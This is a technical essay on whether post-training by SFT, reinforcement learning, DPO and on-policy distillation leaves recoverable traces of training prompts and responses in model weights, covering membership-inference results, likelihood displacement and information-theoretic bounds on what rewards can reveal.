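For reinforcement learning, they needed a model whose training prompts were public. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, without a prior SFT stage or a KL penalty. The roughly 129,000 questions came mostly from public maths collections, such as past AIME papers and the MATH dataset, along with some program-generated reasoning puzzles. Each step used 128 questions with 64 rollouts per question, and a rollout earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

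The sampling here starts from quite different text, a paragraph of plain English with no special markers. It describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, gives the format for the answer and states that a problem follows. Any competent language model would probably continue it with a problem. Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples, and the 7B model very consistently wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer. The questions included "a number of" exact copies from the training set.

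They print one of these copies but give no count, so there is no extraction rate for reinforcement learning to compare with the SFT rate. The rates would be hard to compare anyway, because the two halves of the study use different base models, data and starting texts. OLMo 2 would have allowed a fairer test. Its developers applied SFT, then DPO on 378,000 pairs, then RLVR on 29,900 prompts, so one could search the same million samples for records from each stage, but the study looks only for the SFT records.

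A second measurement covers the whole prompt set. For each of 142,770 training questions, Barbero and colleagues computed the likelihood of the question's text under the Qwen2.5 7B base model and under Open-Reasoner-Zero. Many questions had become likelier, in some cases going from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. (The total is larger than 129,000, perhaps because it counts twice about 13,000 hard questions that Hu and colleagues reused in a final stage for their 32B model.)

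If these are probabilities of writing the whole question after the starting text, they fit the recitations well. At $10^{-5}$, a question should appear about once in 100,000 samples. At $10^{-11}$, the chance of it appearing even once in that many samples is about one in a million. For a question of 40 tokens, this millionfold increase requires the typical probability of each token to rise only from 53% to 75%. The base model could therefore already predict such a question fairly well.

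The last experiment repeats the retraining test. Barbero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero data, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. They drew 100,000 samples from the trained model, used Gemini 2.5 to remove the invalid, incomplete and incorrect ones, and picked 57,000 of the rest at random. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on these samples, and it scored about as well on four maths benchmarks as the model trained on the original questions.

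This shows that a model trained by reinforcement learning can supply usable practice problems. It is weak evidence that the model remembers its training prompts, because new problems of the same type might have worked equally well, and Gemini's filtering added outside knowledge. Qwen models' scores on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks, are also easy to raise. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by training it with random rewards. Similar scores after training on two different problem sets therefore do not show that the sets are alike.

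### Why a prompt might become likelier

The harder puzzle is why the likelihoods rose. Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open but offer what they call mathematical speculation. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ raises the probability of a response $o$ to a question $q$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of writing the question itself changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(q) \approx \eta\, a(o), \qquad a(o) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q)$$

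The quantity $a(o)$ is the dot product of the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely and the direction that makes the question more likely. If the two directions partly align, training on the response also makes the question more likely. Such alignment seems plausible for a polynomial long division and the exercise that calls for it, since both consist of polynomials in similar notation.

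Their formula describes imitation. In GRPO, the advantages that weight the rollouts add up to zero within each group. For pass-or-fail rewards, leaving out the KL term and the division by length, the same step gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(q) \approx \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\, a(o_i) = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar a_{\text{right}} - \bar a_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that were right and the two averages are over right and wrong rollouts. Whatever the right and wrong rollouts have in common cancels out. A wrong long division is also full of polynomials, so the overlap that would raise the question's likelihood in SFT mostly disappears here. The question gains only if successful rollouts line up with it better than failed ones do. (With PPO's learned baseline, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero, the cancellation is only approximate.)

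The formula also covers only the updates from the question's own rollouts, and there were few of these. The main stage for the 32B model ran for 1,100 steps of 128 questions, about 1.1 passes through the data, with one model update per step. If the 7B run was of similar length, a typical question contributed to one or two updates out of about a thousand. In that case, either those updates had a very large effect or the million-fold increase had another cause.

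One hypothesis is that rollouts imprint the question by restating it. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, trained a small classifier to detect such restatement and found it in 71–86% of the answers that three open reasoning models gave to GSM8K problems. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that including the prompt twice hardly helps models that reason step by step, and that their reasoning often begins by repeating part of the prompt anyway.

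By the formula, however, restating the question can raise its likelihood only if restating correlates with success. There is some evidence that it does. In one model, Hao and colleagues found that answers restating the question were correct 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the rest, although the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Inserting a restatement into failed answers raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models but did not help a base model without reasoning training, the kind Open-Reasoner-Zero started from. The model Hao and colleagues studied most closely had also learned to reason by imitating another model's answers. Many restatements are paraphrases ("The problem is asking for the radius..."), which would not teach the exact wording.

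A second hypothesis is that reinforcement learning on maths shifts the model's predictions more generally. It could make mathematical text more likely after this starting text, or make the model more confident overall, which favours text that was already predictable. Such a shift could produce a change like the one from 53% to 75% per token, and the updates from all the other questions would contribute to it. But the shift does not always go this way. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through a run that rewarded incorrect answers. The answers to MATH-500 became more likely, while question and answer together became less likely, so the question text must have lost probability. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less likely. A run with correct rewards may behave differently, but one can't assume that maths training makes maths questions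 more likely.

The third hypothesis is that the model learned the questions in pretraining and reinforcement learning only made them easier to bring out. Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B base model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 21.2% of them word for word. Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The Qwen model completed none of the questions in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B started from the same Qwen model, and its training questions came largely from similar public collections, including MATH.

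Reinforcement learning can make a model recall more of the text it memorized earlier, even when the new training doesn't include that text. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses. They tested the models on the addresses of 200 people in the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email, excluding addresses that could be guessed from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 15.5% before the training and 37.0% after it, while Qwen3-8B went from 0.5% to 5.0%. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so they were not simply guessing more often. These figures come from each model's best checkpoint, which somewhat overstates the increase. The training was also similar to the test, since recalling facts is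 more like recalling addresses than solving maths problems is like reciting the problems themselves.

Still, the result undercuts the simplest reading of the rising likelihoods, which is that the model memorized the questions during reinforcement learning. If training on trivia can more than double the recall of email addresses that appear nowhere in the training questions, a question that becomes likelier after reinforcement learning may have been learned earlier. For public maths problems and a Qwen base model, pretraining plus some general shift looks like the more economical explanation, though it hasn't been established.

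### The missing control

Settling this would take a control set of questions from the same collections, set aside at random after any filtering for difficulty and never used in the run. The test would compare how much the likelihood of used and unused questions changes between the base model and the trained one. This would separate what the run learned about particular prompts from its effect on maths questions in general. Questions left over from filtering would make a poor control, because Hu and colleagues threw out problems that a model nearly always or never solved. The test also needs some questions written after the base model's training data ended, to separate out the effect of pretraining.

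| Hypothesis | Unused questions from the same collection | Used questions written after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts restate the question | Rise less than used ones | Rise more than unused new ones |
| General shift towards maths questions | Rise as much as used ones | Rise as much as unused new ones |
| Text learned in pretraining | Rise as much as used ones, if equally familiar | Little or no rise |

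If the questions used in training did rise more, one could repeat the run, leaving the restated words out of the update. If the gap persisted, restating would not be the cause, and the leading candidate would be the gradient alignment that Barbero and colleagues describe.

One experiment on reinforcement learning does use questions held out of training as a control, but it tests memory of rollout text rather than prompts. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with GRPO on datasets of 3,609 knowledge questions each. They collected false statements that the models made on the way to a correct answer, so that the reward reinforced the statements too. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model picked the falsehood before the update and at later checkpoints. That rate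 rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions that the models did not train on.

The second number is too small for a general shift to be the main cause. A direct measurement also showed that the log-probability of the reinforced statements jumped right after the update and stayed up, with no comparable jump for the others. The model retained statements just as well when it had retracted them in the same answer. The effect was generally strongest on questions with few correct rollouts, which is consistent with GRPO giving a larger advantage to rare successes.

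So a single pass of reinforcement learning can imprint particular sentences that the model wrote, even though the reward did not target them. This lends some support to the idea that restated questions leave a trace. But the effect is modest, and picking a statement from a list of four is far easier than reciting it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal also measured log-probabilities given the original question, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero had to generate the question.

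## The case that preference optimization belongs with imitation

Feng and colleagues argue that DPO leaves a much stronger trace of its data than reinforcement learning does, because the loss that trains the final model includes the stored responses. A preference label carries at most one bit, no more than a pass-or-fail reward, so the two methods would leave equally faint traces if the information in the judgment determined the size of the imprint. On this view, the imprint comes from the text attached to the label.

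### The DPO gradient

The DPO loss depends on a single number, the margin $m$, which measures how much further the chosen response has moved from the reference model than the rejected one has:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-\mid q)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model never changes, so its terms drop out of the gradient. A training step therefore moves the weights along

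$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where $g^+ = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o^+\mid q)$ is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and $g^-$ is the same for the rejected one. Each is a sum over all the tokens of its response. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, is the weight on the pair.

Suppose the two long divisions of the polynomial have 300 tokens each, and $\beta$ is 0.4, the value Feng and colleagues used. The reference model gives the correct division a log-probability of −150 and the one with the slipped sign −160. Training might then go like this:

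| Point in training | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Margin | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −150 | −160 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Middle | −149 | −164 | 5 | 0.048 |
| Late | −148 | −168 | 10 | 0.007 |

By the last row, the weight has shrunk by a factor of 28 and the pair has almost stopped contributing. Yet the chance of sampling the whole correct division has only risen from about 1 in $10^{65}$ to 1 in $10^{64}$. SFT would still be training on that text with a coefficient of 1. So DPO can fit a pair closely without making the model likely to reproduce either response.

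Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) isolate the label's contribution in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*. Swapping the two labels changes the update by exactly $\beta(g^+ - g^-)$, whatever the current margin. The texts set a direction, and the label determines which way the weights move along it. To hide annotators' opinions, they randomly rescale each pair's loss and sometimes reverse it, which adds noise along that one direction instead of to every weight. Their method assumes that the prompts and responses are public and does not protect them.

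The one-bit limit therefore doesn't settle much here, because it covers only the label, and the direction of a DPO update also depends on two texts from the dataset. One can compute the direction of a policy gradient without knowing the judgment too, but that direction depends on a rollout the model has just written.

However, DPO does not push equally on every token. The chosen and rejected responses have the same tokens in the same context until they first differ, so the gradients from those tokens cancel exactly. If the rejected division matches the chosen one until a sign error at token 200, DPO puts no direct pressure on the first 199 tokens, while SFT would train on all 300.

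### How the same pair reaches a model under PPO

PPO-based RLHF and DPO aim at the same thing, which is to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal model for a reward $r$ satisfies

$$r(q,o) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)} + \beta\log Z(q)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $Z$ depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, the $Z$ terms cancel. The language model can therefore stand in for the reward model in a loss on pairs, and that loss is DPO's.

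PPO uses the preference pairs only to train the reward model, with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(q,o^+) - r(q,o^-))$. If the language model happens to write something like the correct division, that output will probably get a high score, and the update will reinforce what the model wrote, not the stored text.

DPO learns only from the texts in its dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO has no preference signal for a response outside that dataset, whereas a reward model can score anything the language model writes.

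### A membership test for preference pairs

Feng and colleagues test for this difference by comparing the trained model with a reference model, usually the SFT model it started from:

$$\rho(o) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}, \qquad \Delta\rho = \rho(o^+) - \rho(o^-)$$

A high ratio marks a chosen response as a likely training example, and a low ratio does so for a rejected one. For the whole pair, the test uses the difference $\Delta\rho$. They trained models of several sizes on two datasets. One has answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more votes is the chosen one. The other has texts based on IMDB film reviews, where the more positive text is the chosen one. These are the AUCs for whole pairs:

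| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange the gap is large for every model. For Mistral-7B after DPO, testing single responses gives an AUC of 0.80 for chosen responses and 0.76 for rejected ones, so testing the pair works better than testing either response alone. The tester also doesn't need the exact starting model. When Feng and colleagues used the 3B version of OpenLLaMA as the reference for the 7B version, or the other way round, the pair AUC was still 0.86 to 0.88. Older tests that don't use this ratio scored much lower, from 0.54 to 0.63 on the same Mistral model.

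PPO did learn the preferences. Its responses scored −0.77 on average with the reward model, compared with −1.04 for DPO and −1.92 for the base model. The comparison with DPO favors PPO because PPO trains for this score, but the improvement over the base model shows that PPO learned the judgments without retaining a detectable trace of the responses being judged.

### Why task difficulty matters

On IMDB, Mistral-7B distinguished chosen from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of the first pass through the training data. Feng and colleagues attribute the low AUC to the ease of the task, which a large model solves by generalizing.

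The weight in the DPO gradient suggests how this works. Once a model has learned the general rule on IMDB that the positive text is preferred, its margin is wide on nearly every pair, including pairs it hasn't trained on yet. The weights on those pairs are therefore small, and training adds little that is specific to a pair. Stack Exchange votes on technical answers depend on timing, taste and small details, so no simple rule predicts them well. To keep lowering its loss, the model probably has to learn many of those pairs one by one. The results for model size fit this account, since training left a fainter trace in the larger models on IMDB but not on Stack Exchange.

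DPO's imprint depends on how much of the preference data the model can't predict. Subjective or noisy labels should therefore leave the strongest traces. This is unfortunate because subjective judgments are the ones annotators are most likely to want to keep private.

### How fair the comparison is

The SFT model scored only 0.55 on the same Stack Exchange pairs, even though Feng and colleagues used the same 80,000 examples for SFT, PPO and DPO. The AUC was only 0.53 on the chosen responses, which the SFT model trained on twice, and 0.61 on the rejected responses, which it never trained on.

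This is hard to square with the view that a fixed target text determines how strongly training imprints its prompts, because SFT has the most direct target. The training settings offer one explanation. DPO ran for three passes at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, about 6 times the rate for SFT and 9 times that for PPO. The test also favours DPO, since it measures the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and SFT doesn't train on that gap. Some of the difference between 0.93 and 0.55 must come from these choices, but we can't tell how much without a run at matched settings.

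PPO's 0.52 supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. The language model had already trained on the chosen responses during SFT, but the PPO stage doesn't use the stored responses. Since the test divides by the SFT model's probabilities, one would expect a chance result. PPO did train on the prompts, but the test measures how likely the stored responses are, which is little evidence of whether the prompts left a trace. Membership tests for RLVR use the model's own responses instead. PPO also skipped examples over a length limit, so it may have excluded some of the tested pairs. Feng and colleagues tested the language models but not the reward model, where one would expect the pairs to leave a trace.

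A more realistic pipeline gives a weaker result for DPO. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the finished OLMo 2 models on examples from each training stage. They matched the training examples to unused ones so closely that a classifier using only the words couldn't tell them apart. Averaged over tests and model sizes, the AUC was 0.50 for DPO examples and 0.57 and 0.60 for two sets of SFT examples. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between stages mostly to the type of data, since curated maths problems are the easiest to detect.

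The result doesn't contradict the 0.93, because none of the tests compares a model with its version before DPO, and tests of this kind also did poorly on Feng and colleagues' models. The DPO sample is small too, with 113 training examples for the 1B model. The result still shows that an outsider with ordinary tools may find no trace of DPO data in a model trained with a normal pipeline.

Another result supports the idea that the trace comes from the stored text. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies Feng and colleagues' approach to DPO models trained on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. The AUC fell close to 0.5 when the models were trained on synthetic pairs instead of the originals. Fine-tuning with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the model, did not protect the data as well.

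### The theory behind the ranking

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO overfits more than PPO. They bound the gap between each model's reward and the best achievable reward using three errors: $\varepsilon_r$ in the estimated reward, $\varepsilon_x$ from having only a sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ from having only a sample of responses.

| Method | Shortfall on the preference data | Shortfall on the whole population |
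|---|---|---|
| DPO | at most $2\varepsilon_r$ | at most $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x + 2\varepsilon_y$ |
| PPO | at most $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x$ | at most $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x$ |

(The proof in their appendix has $\varepsilon_y$ in place of $\varepsilon_x$ for PPO on the preference data.) They take the table to show that DPO overfits, doing better than PPO on its training data and worse elsewhere. But the table gives upper bounds. A model that falls short by at most 4 points can still do worse than one that falls short by at most 6, so the bounds don't establish which method overfits more.

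The analysis also drops the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. This is a big simplification for PPO and a stranger one for DPO, where $\beta$ multiplies the whole gradient, so the model would learn nothing from the actual DPO loss at $\beta = 0$.

A further theorem gives a lower bound on the score of an ideal membership inference test. The bound rises as the algorithm overfits more and as it trains on fewer examples. The argument assumes that the losses on different examples are independent and identically distributed, which is doubtful for examples that train the same weights, especially two responses to one prompt. In a later revision, Feng and colleagues added a second assumption, that the algorithm overfits to the same degree given the rest of the training data. The theorem applies to any algorithm that overfits, so it can't rank DPO above PPO unless the earlier bounds do.

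The theory therefore gives a reason to expect the ranking but doesn't prove it. The PPO stage never trains the language model on the stored responses, and this simpler fact explains the Stack Exchange result about as well without those assumptions.

### When both responses become less likely

In the worked pair, the chosen response became slightly more likely, but DPO doesn't require this. If the log-probability of the correct division fell from −150 to −155 and that of the faulty one from −160 to −175, the margin would still be 10, so the loss and the weight would be the same as in the last row. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen responses become less likely as the loss goes down.

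A first-order calculation shows when to expect it. After a step of size $\eta$ on a pair with weight $w$,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(o^+\mid q) \approx \eta\,w\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\cdot g^-\right)$$

The first term is the effect of pushing the chosen response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it outweighs the first if the two gradients point in similar directions and $g^-$ is large enough. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score of the same form, with the model's internal representations in place of the gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher similarity scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

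The effect can be drastic even with one prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

More preference training can further lower the probability of a chosen response. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and tracked the probability of each chosen summary over four passes. Of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass. Repetition made most of these summaries less likely, whereas in SFT it makes a stored text easier to recite.

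Pipano and colleagues also show that the DPO loss fits a second objective, which penalizes drift from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset would earn at least as much reward, the optimal solutions give every response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. This result describes ideal solutions rather than the course of training, but it shows that the loss need not keep the chosen responses probable.

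In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a small Pythia model trained on a dataset of human preferences shifted the lost probability towards outputs in which it already had high confidence. After training, such a model's outputs may resemble its earlier ones more than the dataset.

Preference optimization could still leave an imprint. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected responses also lose probability on held-out test pairs, but a membership test can still work if training pairs move differently from unused ones. Feng and colleagues' pair score may understate the difference because it subtracts raw ratios. The training pair whose log-probabilities fell by 5 and 15 has ratios of 0.0067 and almost zero, so its $\Delta\rho$ is 0.0067. An unused pair whose log-probabilities fell by 4 and 5 has a $\Delta\rho$ of 0.0116 and would look more like a training example. A score based on the margin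 would rank them correctly, because the margin is 10 for the training pair and 1 for the unused pair.

Displacement makes recitation a poor test for DPO, and DPO training often includes some imitation. Rafailov and colleagues advise developers who lack a suitable SFT model to train on the chosen responses first, and Feng and colleagues did so. Some recipes also add an SFT term to the DPO loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that this term largely suppresses the fall in the chosen responses' probability. If a model recites a chosen response after such training, imitation may be the reason. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement with IPO, so counting regurgitated text may be a poor test there too.

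### Between imitation and reinforcement learning

The line between a fixed text and a fresh one blurs when the model writes the text that developers then store.

| Method | Who writes the text that gets the gradient | Does the same text come back? | What the model learns from besides the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on stored solutions | A person or another model | On every pass | The solution |
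| SFT on its own correct answers | The model | Until someone samples new ones | Which answers were right |
| DPO on an existing dataset | People or other models, as a rule | On every pass | Both responses and the label |
| DPO on fresh samples | The model | Until the next round of sampling | The label |
| On-policy distillation | The model | Rarely | A teacher's score for every token |
| PPO and GRPO | The model | Rarely | A score for each rollout |

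SFT on a model's own correct answers is closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, the average policy gradient for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,g] = p\;\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{right}]$$

where $g$ is the direction that makes a rollout more likely and $p$ is the success rate. SFT on the correct rollouts follows the same direction without the factor $p$. For the first step, then, the two methods differ only in how much they weight each prompt. They come apart when training continues. Reinforcement learning samples new answers from the changed model, while SFT goes back to the same file, and each pass brings it nearer to memorizing those particular answers. What matters for the imprint is thus how often a text returns, and the form of the loss doesn't reveal that.

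DPO on fresh samples also trains on the model's own responses, which can't expose anyone else's solution unless the prompt or earlier training supplied it. But it can still cause displacement. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write both responses to unsafe prompts and trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts in their datasets, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

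*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much more students pick up from a model's text than from its labels. It measures how far a judge model favours students that learned from it. The average bias was 23.6% for students trained by SFT on the judge's text, and 5.2% for students trained by DPO on sampled responses that the judge only labelled. This reflects a transfer of style and taste, though, not memory of particular examples.

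Training on a model's own text also has an advantage when developers set a mathematical limit in advance on how much any one prompt can change the model. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) compares methods under such a limit. GRPO still gained 2.5 points on MATH and 3.6 on GSM8K, while SFT on worked solutions lost about half a point on each, within the margin of error. The same SFT procedure did as well as GRPO on a short-answer common-sense test, so the problem seems to be long target texts, where most of the training signal concerns wording.

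On-policy distillation is the hardest case for the view that strong imprinting depends on a fixed target. In one version, the teacher sees a stored reference answer and the student doesn't, so the answer shapes the feedback on the student's rollouts but is never a target. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) nevertheless detected the training records with an average AUC of 0.875 across 15 models in maths, medicine and programming.

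Their test samples eight new rollouts from the trained model and compares each token's probability with the highest that any of eight comparison models gives it. The comparison models were trained on similar data without the record in question. For one maths model, only about 7% of the tokens were more likely under the trained model than under all eight comparison models, and most of the evidence came from those tokens. Existing tests, which mostly score the stored answer, averaged at best 0.614, or 0.826 when applied to the new rollouts.

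So a method can leave a clear imprint of a text that is never a target in its loss. PPO may leave a weaker imprint, because a reward model provides one number per rollout, while the teacher here provides detailed information at every token. But Feng and colleagues tested PPO only on stored responses, where Lu and colleagues' student models showed the weakest imprint.

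## What a limit on reward information does and does not limit

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so an episode can leave at most one bit of information about the answer key in the weights. This limit does not apply to information about the prompt, which enters the update directly.

### How the answer key reaches the weights

For a full run of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, let $X$ be the training prompts, $K$ the answer key, $W$ the final weights, and $R_1, \dots, R_N$ the rewards in the order they arrive. Let $U$ be all the random choices in the run, such as the order of the prompts and the random draws used to sample each token. The starting weights are public.

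Anyone who knows $X$ and $U$ can work out the first batch of rollouts without the key. The key comes in only when the checker grades them. Those rewards and rollouts give the first update, the updated model and $U$ give the next rollouts, and so on to the end of the run. So

$$W = f(X, U, R_1, \dots, R_N)$$

for some function $f$ that does not involve $K$. Processing data cannot add information to it, so the weights reveal no more about the key than the rewards do:

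$$I(W;K\mid X,U) \;\le\; I(R_1,\dots,R_N;K\mid X,U) \;\le\; H(R_1,\dots,R_N\mid X,U) \;\le\; N$$

The last step holds because each of the $N$ rewards has at most one bit of entropy. Thinking Machines derived a similar limit for a single update, and this version covers the whole run. An observer who doesn't know $U$ learns no more about the key than one who does, because the random choices are independent of the key.

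The limit holds only if information from the answer key reaches the model solely through the reward. It fails if the prompts contain hints from the key or if the loss includes an imitation term on reference solutions. It also becomes very loose when feedback is dense, as in the on-policy distillation that Lu and colleagues audited.

In RLHF, $K$ is the set of human judgments. The reward is a score with many possible values, so an episode can carry more than one bit. But the judgments reach the language model only through the reward model, and each is a choice between two responses. If the texts of the pairs are already known, a language model trained with 50,000 judgments can reveal at most 50,000 bits about those judgments, however many episodes the run has.

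### Why the limit does not cover the prompts

The derivation breaks at the first step if $X$ and $K$ swap places. The prompts appear in $f$ directly, alongside the rewards, so the entropy of the rewards puts no ceiling on what the weights reveal about them. Only two general ceilings remain:

$$I(W;X\mid K,U) \;\le\; \min\big(H(X),\,H(W)\big)$$

These are the information in the prompts themselves and the information the weights can hold.

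A single update can contain more information about its prompt than the reward carries. Suppose training consists of one rollout to one prompt, and an auditor has the starting weights, the trained weights, the random choices and a list of 131,072 prompts that includes the right one. The auditor can generate the rollout for every prompt on the list, compute the update it would cause under either reward, and look for the one that matches the trained weights. Two prompts will almost never produce the same update, so the auditor can identify the prompt, gaining 17 bits from an episode whose reward carried at most one. In a real run, thousands of updates accumulate and outsiders don't know the random choices, so recovering a prompt is much harder, but the one-bit limit on each reward does not rule it out.

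The reward still affects the prompt's imprint because it determines whether there is an update. When the rewards for a prompt's rollouts differ, the update is a vector with one number for each trained weight, and every number depends on the prompt.

The total information about the training records splits accordingly:

$$I(W;X,K\mid U) = I(W;X\mid U) + I(W;K\mid X,U)$$

The argument that rewards carry few bits of information limits the last term. Barbero and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning stores its prompts is about the other term, so both can be right.

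### When the prompt determines the answer

Maths problems complicate this because the question can determine the answer. The polynomial exercise has one correct quotient, which follows from the exercise itself. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, write this as $H(Y\mid X)=0$, meaning that the question $X$ leaves no uncertainty about the answer $Y$. If the key contains no mistakes, $I(W;K\mid X,U)$ is then zero regardless of the number of rewards.

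This happens because Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Training changes how easily the model can get from the question to the answer. Mao and colleagues describe this with predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a restricted class of predictors can use. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase through computation. The earlier figures of up to one bit per rollout therefore apply to an observer who can't solve the problems and treats the answer key as unknown. They are a strict limit for things the prompt does not determine, such as a person's preference, an arbitrary code or a wrong label.

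Hiding the answer key therefore also protects little if people can recover the questions from the model's weights. If a model recites the polynomial exercise, anyone who can do long division can work out the answer.

### Counting prompts against parameters

How much room would prompts take up? Suppose a developer has 20,000 candidate prompts and trains on 10,000 of them. The number of possible selections is $\binom{20{,}000}{10{,}000}$, so naming the right one takes

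$$\log_2\binom{20{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 19{,}993 \text{ bits,}$$

or about one bit per candidate. Storing the text takes far more. At an assumed 150 bits per prompt (150 tokens at the usual rate of about one bit each), 10,000 prompts come to 1.5 million bits. Which figure matters depends on what the observer already has. Someone who holds the list of candidates can recover all the text from the 20,000 bits, while someone without it needs the full 1.5 million.

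Comparing these with a model's capacity requires an estimate of how much a parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style transformers on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random, which contain no pattern to learn. If a sequence has 1,000 bits of entropy and the trained model's probabilities would compress it to 400, the model must have stored 600 bits about it. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

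The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sets it beside the older estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from synthetic facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers on data with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports 2.0 to 2.5 bits with rank-1 LoRA on two small Qwen2.5 models, though the readings were still rising when training stopped. On a 2.2-million-parameter model, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as one of the same size on the attention layers.

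The rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Here is how it compares:

| Quantity | Bits | Per training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Which 10,000 of 20,000 prompts the run used | 20,000 | 2 |
| Rewards, with 32 rollouts per prompt | at most 320,000 | 32 |
| Text of the 10,000 prompts | 1,500,000 | 150 |
| Adapter capacity at 0.8 bits per parameter | 2,400,000 | 240 |
| Adapter capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 6,000,000 | 600 |
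| Adapter capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 10,800,000 | 1,080 |

Even on the lowest estimate, the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has room for the text of every prompt, so capacity alone rules out neither a membership list nor full recitation. The rewards row shows that if the one-bit limit applied to prompts, it would rule out storing all their text but would still leave sixteen times the space a membership list needs.

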